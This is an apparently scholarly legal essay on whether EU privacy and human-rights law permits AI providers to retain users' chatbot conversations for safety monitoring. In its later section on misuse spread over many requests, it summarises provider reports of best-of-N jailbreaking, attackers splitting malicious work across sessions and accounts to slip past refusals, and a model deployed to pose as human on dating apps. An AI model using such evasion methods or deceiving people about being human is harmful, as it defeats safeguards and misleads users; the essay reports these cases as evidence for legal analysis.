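Users also write about other people, who have not consented. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) raises this problem for agents connected to email or messaging. People who write to the agent's user probably do not know that an AI system may process their messages.

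Mistral relies on contract as its legal basis for moderation and abuse monitoring. This basis covers processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person whose data it is. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to an essential part of the contract. It is not enough for the processing to be useful or mentioned in the contract. European regulators had already written in 2019 guidelines that monitoring customers to prevent fraud is likely to go beyond what a contract makes necessary.

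Mistral could argue that it cannot responsibly provide a model without moderating it. This is reasonable for a filter that blocks a harmful answer immediately, but weaker for storing prompts for 30 days, since the customer has already received the answer. The API raises a further difficulty because Mistral's contract is normally with the business using it, while the prompts may contain data about that business's customers, who have no contract with Mistral.

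Legitimate interests therefore generally seem the most suitable legal basis for voluntary safety monitoring. This basis is also better for users than contract because it gives them the balancing test and the right to object.

### Supervision in Ireland

The woman in Vienna could complain to the Austrian data protection authority. Her case would probably end up with the Irish Data Protection Commission, which leads on cross-border complaints against companies whose main European establishment is in Ireland.

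Most of the Irish authority's work on AI happens before any complaint. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls its approach a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". Companies come voluntarily or the regulator approaches them, and it tries to influence a product before launch. The commission's announcement of the report (Data Protection Commission, 2026) counts about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the contacts about them ended in recommendations. According to Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, AI made up a quarter of the authority's contacts with companies by the time its deputy commissioner, Cathal Ryan, spoke in May.

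A company's main document in these discussions is its legitimate interests assessment, which covers the interest, the necessity and the balance. The regulator can check the result. Newman (2026) reported that an Irish commissioner said in April that the authority can review whether AI providers apply the balancing test correctly when they rely on it for training. But the company writes the first version, and a recommendation does not have the force of a judgment. The procedure also does not give the company immunity. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran quotes the authority as saying that early contact is not "carte blanche or advance approval".

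The main concern of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) about legitimate interests has been model training, so its report is only indirect evidence of how it would judge the retention of conversations for safety monitoring. The report is more directly useful on transparency, which came up in 72% of the supervision unit's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Companies had argued that people could evade a system for detecting fraud or illegal activity if they knew it existed or how it worked. The DPC accepted that some companies believed their reasons were legitimate, but insisted that they inform people before processing their data, since a later explanation does not make up for failing to do so.

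AI providers disclose in their privacy policies that they monitor for misuse. They can probably keep the details of a classifier confidential, since their duty is to explain the purpose and legal basis of the processing. Woollacott reports that the authority also told companies not to rely on notices that are hard to find or not directed at users. By that reasoning, Anthropic's promises about reviewers and access logs would do little to inform consumers, because they appear on a page for business customers.

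The December statement is firmer. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI tools could access. The Data Protection Commission told them that this would be a serious intrusion and would breach the GDPR, and they promised not to do it. The statement does not cover storage for safety. But if an agent copied someone's email into a flagged conversation, and Anthropic then trained its safety models on it, the company would have to explain why that use was different from the training those companies had planned.

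### When the state requires retention, or encourages it

If a legislature ordered AI providers to keep conversations, it would matter little that they are private companies, because a court could apply all seven questions to the legislation, as the Court of Justice did in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The companies would rely on their legal obligation under Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR, and Article 6(3) requires the law imposing that obligation to serve a public interest and be proportionate.

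The EDPS's *Opinion 7/2026 on the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) summarises the case law on what "provided for by law" requires. The legislation must be binding, contain clear and precise rules on its scope and minimum safeguards against abuse, and indicate when and under what conditions anyone may process the data. The need for safeguards is greater when the processing is automated or the data is sensitive.

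A privacy policy can be as clear as a law. Anthropic's retention periods for flagged conversations are more specific than the range in the 2006 directive. But a company can rewrite its policy without a vote or public debate, as Anthropic did between June and October when it loosened its description of who may read stored business data.

A provider can rely on the GDPR, which is itself a law and permits processing for legitimate interests. That is probably enough for a voluntary measure. But Article 6(1)(f) is too vague for anyone to predict from it that a flagged conversation will stay on a server for two years. A police force that relied on such a vague provision for a serious intrusion would very likely lose in court. A company has to fill this gap by informing people. Article 13 requires it to tell them, when it collects their data, the purpose, the legal basis, the legitimate interests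 it pursues, and the storage period or the criteria for setting one.

It is harder to say whether the tests apply when a government encourages a company to keep conversations. In *A. v. France* (1993), a private individual recorded a telephone call with a police officer's help, and the Strasbourg Court held the state responsible because the officer had made a crucial contribution. It took a similar view in *M.M. v. the Netherlands* (2003), where the police had helped a woman connect a recorder to her telephone. A ministry that asked an AI provider to store particular users' conversations, and helped to choose them, would come close to these cases, but a minister's speech in favour of better monitoring would not.

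The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not require them to store everyone's conversations. A provider can cite this duty to show that its interest is serious. It would have more trouble presenting the storage itself as a legal obligation, because the provider chose that method.

### Whether a chatbot is a communications service

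Besides the GDPR, some services are subject to Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which protects the confidentiality of communications. It bars anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting a message unless the users concerned consent, legislation that meets the directive's conditions permits it, or the storage is technically necessary to convey the message. A company's legitimate interest does not override this rule. If the rule covers chatbots, safety monitoring is much harder to justify legally.

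The rule applies to electronic communications services, which since December 2020 have included messaging apps and web-based email. Before then, the definition depended on the transmission of signals, and the Court of Justice held in 2019 that Gmail fell outside it. The new definition, in the European Electronic Communications Code, covers services that let a limited number of people exchange information directly with recipients they choose.

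The better view is that a one-to-one chat with Claude or ChatGPT falls outside the confidentiality rule, though the Court of Justice has not ruled on it. The user is not communicating with another person, and the Code excludes services that provide the content themselves, as a chatbot does when it writes an answer. The Code's preamble could support the opposite view, because it includes some communications with a natural person on only one side. But that passage concerns communications with companies and other legal persons, and if the AI provider is treated as the user's correspondent, it is hardly an outsider intercepting the message.

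The answer changes when a chatbot also lets users talk to one another. If several people talk in one chat and the model sometimes joins in, the service starts to resemble a messaging app. OpenAI's European privacy policy includes messages between users in the content it may monitor. OpenAI could argue that messaging between users is a minor feature inseparable from the chatbot, since the Code exempts such features and gives the chat function in an online game as an example. This argument weakens the more people use the product to talk to one another.

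An email service falls under the confidentiality rule, but an AI agent that reads a mailbox acts at the request of one user, the mailbox's owner. It is doubtful that her permission is enough for the AI company to store her correspondents' messages for its own safety purposes, since the rule refers to the consent of the "users concerned".

### The law on scanning for child abuse material

The nearest precedent concerns messaging and email companies that were voluntarily scanning for child sexual abuse material when that change of definition made them subject to the confidentiality rule. In July 2021 the EU adopted Regulation 2021/1232, which temporarily exempted them from parts of the ePrivacy Directive so that they could detect, report and remove such material. The exemption was due to end in August 2024, but lawmakers extended it to 3 April 2026 while they negotiated a permanent law, including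 whether it should include mandatory detection orders.

On 19 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a second extension, to April 2028. The EDPS responded on 16 February. He accepted that fighting child abuse is an objective of general interest, but found that the regulation still had no clear legal basis under the GDPR. The regulation lifted the ban on reading messages, but its preamble stated that it did not provide a ground for processing the personal data in them. Companies had relied on at least three different grounds: vital interests, a public interest task and legitimate interests.

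The EDPS considered which legal basis could support the scanning. It rejected vital interests because the Court of Justice had held in *Meta* that a social network cannot use them to justify processing in a purely abstract and preventive way. It found legitimate interests doubtful because the Court had also held in that case that a commercial company cannot in principle claim law enforcement as its own interest when that aim is unrelated to its business. Legal obligation could not apply because the scanning was voluntary. This left a task in the public interest, under Article 6(1)(e), and the EDPS recommended amending the regulation to give companies such a task. For example, the task could be to reduce the risk of child abuse on their services, without the regulation specifying how.

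The EDPS also objected that companies had very broad discretion over whether and how to scan. The regulation mentioned strict necessity and proportionality but contained no effective safeguards against general and indiscriminate monitoring. He assessed it against Article 52(1) of the Charter even though it did not require any company to scan. The Charter test therefore applies to legislation that permits private monitoring. In 2020 he had added that guidance from data protection authorities cannot substitute for a basis in law, which matters when a company cites its talks with a regulator.

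Parliament rejected the extension in March, and the law expired on 3 April. The extension came back in July through what Stan (2026), in *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*, calls a rarely used procedure. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had adopted its own version, and at that stage Parliament needed an absolute majority of 360 members to reject or amend it. On 9 July the required majority voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted communications, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). The Danish newspaper B.T., in *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026), reports that a majority again opposed the extension but fell short of the 360 votes needed to reject it.

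The Council gave its final approval on 23 July. Companies may therefore scan chats voluntarily until 2028, except on encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports. The law is in force again after a gap of more than three months.

The EDPS's objection to using vital interests as a legal basis applies to AI providers with little change. OpenAI may be able to rely on vital interests when it alerts a parent to a teenager in danger, but not when it stores everyone's conversations in case of an emergency. The EDPS's doubts about legitimate interests are easier to answer, because a provider looking for attacks on its own service has an interest connected to its business, which a messaging company searching for evidence of crime may lack.

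The regulation also covers only child sexual abuse. If a chatbot's group chats count as a communications service, a provider that scans them for hacking or weapons research cannot use this exemption. It would need the consent of the people in the chat or a different law.

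## How serious an intrusion stored conversations are

The Strasbourg Court, like the Court of Justice in *Digital Rights Ireland*, treats storage as an interference even if nobody looks at the information. In *Amann v. Switzerland* (2000), the Swiss authorities had intercepted a call from a woman at the Soviet embassy in Bern who wanted to order a hair-removal device, and they kept an index card on the businessman who took the call. The card said little, and the government argued that probably no outsider had ever consulted it. The Court held that keeping the card was still an interference.

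The rule makes practical sense because people can rarely find out whether anyone has opened their file. For the woman in Vienna, it means the interference begins when Anthropic stores her question about the router, even if no employee ever reads it.

Almost any storage counts as an interference, so much more depends on how serious the interference is. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police investigating a robbery wanted to know who had used SIM cards in a stolen phone over twelve days. The Court of Justice did not consider this interference serious, so the fight against ordinary crime could justify it. Had it been serious, only the fight against serious crime could have done so. Courts also review serious interferences more strictly, as in *Digital Rights Ireland*, and expect stronger safeguards.

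Courts have no formula for measuring how serious an intrusion is. They ask whether the data includes the content of communications or only metadata, meaning records of who contacted whom, when and from where. They also consider how many people the measure affects, how sensitive the data is, what someone could infer from it, whether the measure operates in secret, and whether it is likely to make people feel watched.

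### Podchasov v. Russia

The European Court of Human Rights' closest case on stored content is *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). The applicant used the messaging app Telegram. Since July 2016, Russian law had required such services to store the content of all messages, calls, pictures and videos for six months, and the related metadata for a year. They also had to give this material, and any information needed to decrypt it, to the police and security services in circumstances specified by law.

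In July 2017 the Federal Security Service (FSB) ordered Telegram to help it decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism-related activities. Telegram refused. All six had used "secret chats", which are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and recipient can read them. The company said it could comply only by creating a back door that would weaken encryption for everyone. One Moscow court fined it and another ordered the app blocked. Podchasov and 34 others challenged the FSB's order, but the Russian courts dismissed their complaint as inadmissible, ruling that the order did not affect their rights.

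The Strasbourg judges accepted that Russia was pursuing legitimate aims, including national security. The government had cited a 2017 attack in St Petersburg and said the attackers had coordinated it through secret chats. But the duty to store messages covered every user, whether or not they were suspected of anything, with no limits by place, period or category of person. The judges called the interference "exceptionally wide-ranging and serious", so they examined the safeguards against abuse with particular attention.

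The judges found the safeguards inadequate. The security services legally needed a court's permission to read messages, but companies had to install equipment that gave the services direct remote access at all times, so officers did not have to show anyone a warrant. The judges also found the duty to decrypt disproportionate, because the government had offered nothing to refute the claim that complying would weaken encryption for all users.

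In *Podchasov*, the European Court of Human Rights concluded that the law violated Article 8. It added that the law impaired "the very essence" of the right to private life in so far as it gave public authorities general access to the content of communications without sufficient safeguards. The Court made this second finding while deciding whether the law was necessary in a democratic society, and its other findings would probably have been enough for a violation. It later repeated the finding about the essence of the right in *Vorobyev and Others*.

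An AI provider's store of conversations resembles the Russian one in what it contains and whom it covers. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for two years, four times as long as Russia required for message content. But Russia was responsible for Telegram's storage only because its law required it, and the FSB could reach the data directly. None of the four AI providers describes similar access. A company can also close a user's account or report her to the police, but it cannot arrest her. The judges' reasoning about storing everyone's messages is therefore useful for assessing AI providers, but their criticism of the FSB's access mostly does not apply.

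### Schrems and the essence of the right

Under the Charter, a measure that fails the essence test is unlawful whatever its benefits. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied that test to the content of communications in *Schrems* (2015). Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish data protection commissioner in June 2013 that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending users' data to the United States. Edward Snowden had by then revealed the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The European Commission had decided in 2000 that American companies protected such data adequately if they signed up to a set of "safe harbour" principles. The commissioner rejected the complaint because he considered himself bound by that decision and saw no evidence that the NSA had accessed Schrems's data.

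The Court of Justice declared the Commission's decision invalid because the Commission had never found that the United States in fact ensured adequate protection. The court did not examine in detail what American law allowed, but it held that legislation compromises the essence of the right to private life if it gives public authorities "access on a generalised basis to the content of electronic communications". A year earlier, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, it had found that the directive did not compromise that essence because it covered only metadata.

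Under the judgment, storing everyone's data without distinction goes beyond what is strictly necessary, whereas giving the authorities general access to content compromises the essence of the right. An AI provider that stores all its users' conversations therefore has a problem with necessity but does not automatically breach that essence.

The Council of the European Union's *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2023) assessed a proposal to let national authorities order a messaging service to scan all its users' messages for child sexual abuse. The Council's lawyers saw a serious risk that this would compromise the essence of the right to privacy, even if the scanning were automated, because confidentiality would no longer protect any content or user on that service. Their opinion is legal advice that no court has confirmed, and it concerns state-ordered scanning of messages between people.

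*Schrems* and *Podchasov* refer to public authorities, so their wording does not cover a provider that scans conversations on its own initiative. The legitimate interests test also has no separate step for assessing whether the essence of the right is respected. That question would become relevant if a law ordered AI providers to scan conversations or gave the authorities general access to their logs. Until then, a provider's storage of content makes the interference more serious, but a court can still weigh it against the benefits.

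### What people tell chatbots

The content of a conversation can be as trivial as a request for a pasta recipe, so the seriousness of the intrusion depends partly on what people write. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, studied 300 users who obtained their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR's right of access and donated them. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. The histories contained about 138,000 conversations, with 825,000 pairs of prompts and answers.

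The researchers used GPT-4o to label the text, and it labeled 35% of the conversations as containing personal data. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%, followed by finance at 9.4% and mental health at 5.7%. In a sample that people also checked, the model's accuracy on personal data was 79%. The participants were heavy users, since each needed at least 100 conversations to take part. But donating an existing history has a large advantage over recording new conversations, because people had written most of it without knowing that researchers would read it.

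*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reports a similar rate, though it counts messages. Of 1.24 million messages collected from ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, 34.5% contained personal information. Most of it concerned ordinary matters such as work and daily habits. Only 1.7% of these disclosures, or about 7,300 messages, concerned sex or dating, and 1.5%, or about 6,400, concerned political views. A provider that keeps whole histories will still hold such sensitive disclosures from many of its users, even if most of their messages are harmless.

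In the Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a survey of 3,488 American adults, 18% said they used chatbots to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about. *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders who use language models, argues that such conversations create far more sensitive records than search logs, because users explain their problems in detail, while a company has to guess them from a few search terms.

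In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), more than 80% of the users surveyed rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered these conversations more sensitive than emails or social media posts but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls, whose content courts already protect strongly.

The number of people affected is easier to judge. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that about half of American adults use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024. In *Schrems*, the judges gave the large number of people at risk as one reason for strict review. The Council of the European Union's lawyers wrote that scanning a single messaging service is still general if using that service is the only thing that connects a person with the crime. Similar reasoning could apply to an AI provider that argues it stores only its own customers'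 data.

Counting users also leaves out the people they write about. Karnam and colleagues counted mentions of family and friends in 12.8% of their participants' exchanges. If the woman in Vienna asks Claude how to help her sister through a depression, Anthropic also stores health information about the sister. The sister did not accept any terms, probably doesn't know the conversation exists, and cannot delete it because the account isn't hers. The argument that people can avoid storage by not using a chatbot does not apply to her.

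### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, and to data revealing, for example, ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs. A company may process such data only if one of the article's exceptions applies, and legitimate interests are not among them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this ban broadly in *OT* (2022). Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of this information online, including their partners' names. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but a reader can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that publishing data that can indirectly reveal such a fact counts as processing sensitive data. It also found the interference serious,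 partly because the combined data gave a detailed picture of private life and partly because anyone on the internet could see it. Providers' logs also give a detailed picture of private life, but they are not publicly available online.

A year later, in *Meta*, the Court of Justice went further and held that the ban applies whether or not the inferred fact is true, and whether or not the company wanted to learn it. If a company collects data as a block and cannot separate the items when it collects them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban.

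A long chat history fits that description well. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then gave the remaining messages of 1,057 users to Llama 3.3 to test how much it could infer. Llama 3.3 is an open model that newer systems have long outperformed. They measured its guesses by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the labels a model assigns are correct and when it finds more of the people each label fits. The model scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, compared with 0.26 and 0.52 for always guessing the most common answer.

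Country and gender are not sensitive data under Article 9. In a smaller group of 212 Indian users, the model also guessed religion, with a score of 0.71, and voting preference, with a score of 0.52. The religion score is hard to interpret because a model can do fairly well by always naming the majority religion. Many of the other guesses relied on stereotypes. The model misclassified nearly half of the women as men, often because they had asked technical questions, and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. Under *Meta*, a provider could not avoid Article 9's ban by pointing to its model's mistakes, and a wrong guess about someone's religion or politics may harm that person more than a correct one.

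Taken literally, these judgments would turn almost any large collection of text into sensitive data. The Court of Justice allowed some flexibility in *GC and Others* (2019), where it applied the ban to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so they did not have to check every page in advance. An AI provider could ask for the same treatment, since it cannot know what a user will type. But a search engine links to pages that others have published, while an AI provider chooses to store private conversations and runs software over them. It is unclear whether the court would accept the comparison. If not, the provider would need explicit consent or another exception, such as legislation serving a substantial public interest, and a favourable balance of interests would not be enough.

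### Whether monitoring changes what people ask

Courts count the feeling of being watched as part of the harm, and they have generally inferred it from how a measure works instead of asking for proof. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) now provides some proof. The study followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks. On 19 occasions, participants read a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic, and each time they were randomly assigned a version that either mentioned the tracking of people's data or did not. For example, one control article covered abortion bans in American states, and its counterpart described women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that someone would use the data against them.

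After reading about tracking, the same people were less comfortable looking for information, giving their opinion and disclosing facts about themselves. The odds of feeling comfortable fell by about 13% for searching and by 23% for disclosing, and comfort with giving an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. These effects are small, but the reminders were also weak and barely changed how closely people felt watched. People who received more reminders over the six weeks did not become clearly less comfortable overall, so the experiment is better evidence of a temporary reaction than of a lasting habit. Penney's 2016 study, also cited in the paper, found that visits to 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles dropped after the Snowden revelations.

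Evidence on chatbots is thinner. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) studied people who share language model accounts and may see one another's prompts. Some avoided topics, wrote more formally or toned down intimate questions before sending them. But some were more relaxed sharing with strangers than with close friends or siblings, so an unknown reviewer at an AI company might inhibit people less than someone close to them would. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), ten students tried a chatbot with a privacy notice panel. Only one had mentioned faking details to protect sensitive information before the study, compared with seven afterwards. The sample is tiny, and the panel was meant to teach caution.

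Most users don't seem very inhibited so far. Karnam and colleagues found that people disclosed more kinds of personal data over time, and the participants in *A Conditional Companion* hardly discussed privacy in detail. A provider could take this as a sign that its monitoring does little harm, but it may also mean that people don't know about the monitoring. Christakis (2026) compared several assistants in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, and according to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, only Gemini prominently warns users about human reviewers in its interface. Christakis argues that uncertainty about confidentiality is enough to make users censor themselves.

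Companies' storage of conversations is less secret than state surveillance because their policies disclose it, but a user who never learns that a classifier flagged her conversation cannot object to the flag. A clear warning makes the storage less secret but may discourage someone from asking about a symptom or a violent partner. Providers can avoid that effect with a vague policy, but only by leaving users poorly informed about the storage.

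### Three reasons to think it milder

Private life is wider than correspondence, so storing a conversation with an AI can intrude on the user's privacy even though no other person takes part. A company that copied someone's diary would also intrude on the writer's privacy, although a diary has no recipient. An AI provider can still argue that its users are talking to a machine. This argument has some force where the law protects communication between people, and it weakens any comparison with *Schrems*. But the absence of a human listener may also make the record more intimate. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The exact figure deserves caution, because DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and, as PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets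 to chatbots* (2026) explains, reported unweighted results from an online panel.

The provider can also point out that it has to process the text to answer, unlike a postal service, which can deliver a letter unopened. But this justifies processing only for as long as the answer requires, and zero data retention shows that a provider can answer a question without storing it afterwards. The argument is strongest for chats that a user keeps in her history, because a safety check then uses a copy that she wants to exist. It fails for copies of temporary chats and for conversations that a provider keeps after the user has tried to delete them.

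The strongest of the three arguments is that software reads the conversations. A human analyst might recognise a neighbour or gossip about a conversation, but a classifier that looks for signs of hacking does neither. The European Court of Human Rights gave the argument some support in *Big Brother Watch* (2021), which held that interference grows as surveillance moves from bulk collection towards examination by an analyst. The Court of Justice was less receptive in *La Quadrature du Net*, where it treated the automated screening of everyone's traffic and location data as a particularly serious interference. The Council of the European Union's lawyers considered the screening of content even more intrusive.

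Automated analysis can also reveal a great deal without a human reader. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used it to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations, too many for a team of reviewers to read. Scans for misuse often lead to human review as well. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai quotes OpenAI's statement that it sends the conversations of users who plan to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who may refer cases to the police.

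Automation therefore reduces the intrusion most when the software stores nothing. If the provider keeps an unflagged chat for 30 days, staff could still read it during that time. Keeping a flagged conversation for two years intrudes much more on the person who wrote it, and if the flag was a mistake, that person did nothing to warrant it. Storing every user's conversations would probably count as a serious interference even when a private company does it, so a court would likely require the company to show that the storage is strictly necessary.

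## The aims of retention and whether it serves them

A court that finds a serious interference next asks what the storage is for, and "safety" is too broad an answer. AI providers use the word for at least nine aims. They try to stop people using their models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and the sexual abuse of children. They look for users at risk of self-harm and users who may be violent towards others. They protect customers from account theft and watch for AI agents that exceed their instructions. They also enforce their terms of service, including some rules with little connection to safety, such as the list of countries where people may use the product.

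One case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how these aims get mixed up. A researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins. The stated goal was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas could also have helped someone design paralysing agents. Anthropic presents this as a case of biological misuse, yet it banned the account for evading its regional restrictions. Preventing a weapon can justify far more intrusion than enforcing a restriction on where Claude is sold, so a court would want to know which aim the retention served.

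### Which aims a company may claim

The main precedent for storing data to protect against attacks is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). Breyer had visited websites run by German federal institutions and wanted to stop them from keeping his IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) after he left. Most of the sites logged every visit, including the page, the time and any search terms the visitor entered. The government said it needed the data to detect denial-of-service attacks, which paralyse a website by flooding it with requests.

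Most German scholars read the national law as allowing a site to use a visitor's data without consent only to provide that visit and charge for it. After the visit, the site had to delete anything it did not need for billing. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a rigid rule. A website operator may have a legitimate interest in keeping the site running beyond any single visit, and a member state cannot exclude storage for that purpose without allowing the interests to be weighed in each case. The judges treated the federal institutions like private operators, so the reasoning also applies to companies.

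*Breyer* gives AI providers only limited support. The Court of Justice did not decide whether the German institutions' logs were necessary or how long the institutions could keep them. The logs also contained much less information than a conversation does.

*Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023) covers more aims. The German competition authority had objected to how Facebook's operator combined users' Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted network security as a legitimate interest, but told the German court to check whether data from outside Facebook was necessary to protect the network. It did not rule out product improvement, but doubted that this could override users' rights when the processing was so extensive and users could not reasonably expect it.

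The ruling behind the EDPS's doubts about voluntary scanning also comes from this list. The court held that helping the police is in principle not an interest of Meta's own, because it is unrelated to the company's business. Meta could process data for that aim only where this was objectively necessary to meet a legal obligation. Clifford Chance's *European Court of Justice in Facebook ruling clarifies interplay between EU competition* (2023) points out that the judges did not say whether a company could rely on the interests of the police as the recipient of the data. They thought it unlikely that a commercial operator like Meta had been given a public task of promoting safety.

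Some of the nine aims pass easily under these two judgments. Protecting the provider's own systems and its customers' accounts is ordinary network security. The GDPR's preamble describes fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. Enforcing terms of service can also qualify, since commercial interests count, but enforcing a rule about sales regions would weigh very little against the privacy of millions of conversations.

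The provider's own interest is less obvious when a user attacks someone else. If a customer uses Claude to break into an airline's systems, the airline suffers the damage. Anthropic can argue that stopping its product from causing harm is part of its business. It can also point out that Article 6(1)(f) covers the interests of third parties, including the airline. The Court of Justice has not ruled on either argument for an AI provider. Both seem sound as long as the provider's response concerns its own product, such as blocking an answer or closing an account. They apply equally to biological weapons and to abusive images that a model generates. They are perhaps most convincing for AI agents that exceed their instructions, because the provider's own product is at fault.

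The arguments weaken when a provider looks for crimes unrelated to its model. If a user mentions an assault he committed years ago and the provider keeps the conversation in case the police ask for it, its aim is very close to the one the judges rejected in *Meta*. A threat of future violence is harder to classify, because the provider may want to use the same log both to stop the model from helping and to warn the authorities, and only the first aim is clearly its own.

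Self-harm is different because the provider wants to protect the same person whose privacy it limits. A provider has a reasonable interest in not selling a product that makes a crisis worse. But a conversation about suicide is usually health data, so the provider would also need one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR to retain it.

### Misuse spread over many requests

On suitability, providers mainly argue that some misuse cannot be detected from any single request. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule in June 2026, it cited best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. A filter that keeps no record of the prompts it has checked cannot detect that they are part of a series.

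Anthropic also cited espionage and extortion campaigns from 2025. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the espionage, which the company detected that September, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. An earlier report, from August 2025, described five main cases, including extortion, employment fraud and ransomware. Internal monitoring had detected these cases, according to The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025).

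The September 2026 report gives more detail about how people divide up their work. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026:

- A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and split the work so that no single session revealed its full intent. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong.
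- Chinese-speaking operators targeted about fifty organisations. A lead AI agent divided the work among other agents, and the group saved target lists and stolen passwords from one session to the next.
- One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 false stories.
- A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human. In two weeks, over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that the deception was not visible from inside any exchange.

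An Iranian case comes closest to a direct comparison. The user worked through 16 free organisation accounts to seek malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when he broke the job into pieces that looked like ordinary web development and spread them over smaller sessions.

These cases are good evidence that misuse can be spread across many requests, but weaker evidence of how much the stored logs helped to find it. Anthropic usually attributes a discovery to "internal investigations" without explaining further. Where it describes the first clue, that clue sometimes came from a source other than stored logs. A tip from researchers who track the Russian Wagner Group led it to an account behind radio propaganda in the Central African Republic. In another case, a classifier blocked a request for help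 with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus, including how easily it spreads. Investigators discovered only afterwards that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Records seem to have been most useful after the first clue, when investigators needed to learn who else was involved.

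The chikungunya case also shows what a provider may miss without records. The platform used a service with zero data retention to hide the content of its requests. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention. Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biology capabilities requires both checking who the users are and having the basic view of their activity that retention provides.

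Anthropic has an interest in defending retention, and it chose the cases itself, describing them as the most notable rather than typical. It does not compare how much misuse it finds with and without stored conversations. The cases also give little direct support to the 30-day requirement that Anthropic introduced in June for its Fable and Mythos models. Only one involved those models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic can fairly reply that it should not have to wait for a disaster with its most capable models. But it also credits the filters on those models with driving one Chinese laboratory to weaker models, and those filters work on requests as they arrive.

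Finding misuse does not always stop it. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. By the time Anthropic banned him, the system was running on the service's own computers with another model. Under *Digital Rights Ireland*, such failures would probably not make an AI provider's retention of conversations unsuitable for its aim.

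### What one message can reveal

The September report covers cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation. It has no category for child abuse, self-harm or violence by individual users, so Anthropic's evidence about divided work does not show that conversation history helps with them. The table lists what history could plausibly add for each aim, but its entries for these three are inferences from the nature of the harm.

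| Aim | What a single exchange can reveal | What earlier exchanges may add |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping cyberattacks | A request for malware | Harmless-looking tasks that form an attack |
| Stopping biological weapons | A request for a dangerous method | The programme behind plausible research |
| Stopping fraud | A request for a fake bank page | One script running across thousands of victims |
| Stopping child abuse | An abusive image or a request for one | Repeated attempts to get round a refusal |
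| Preventing self-harm | A statement of immediate danger | A gradual decline over weeks |
| Preventing violence | An explicit threat | Growing preparation or fixation on one person |
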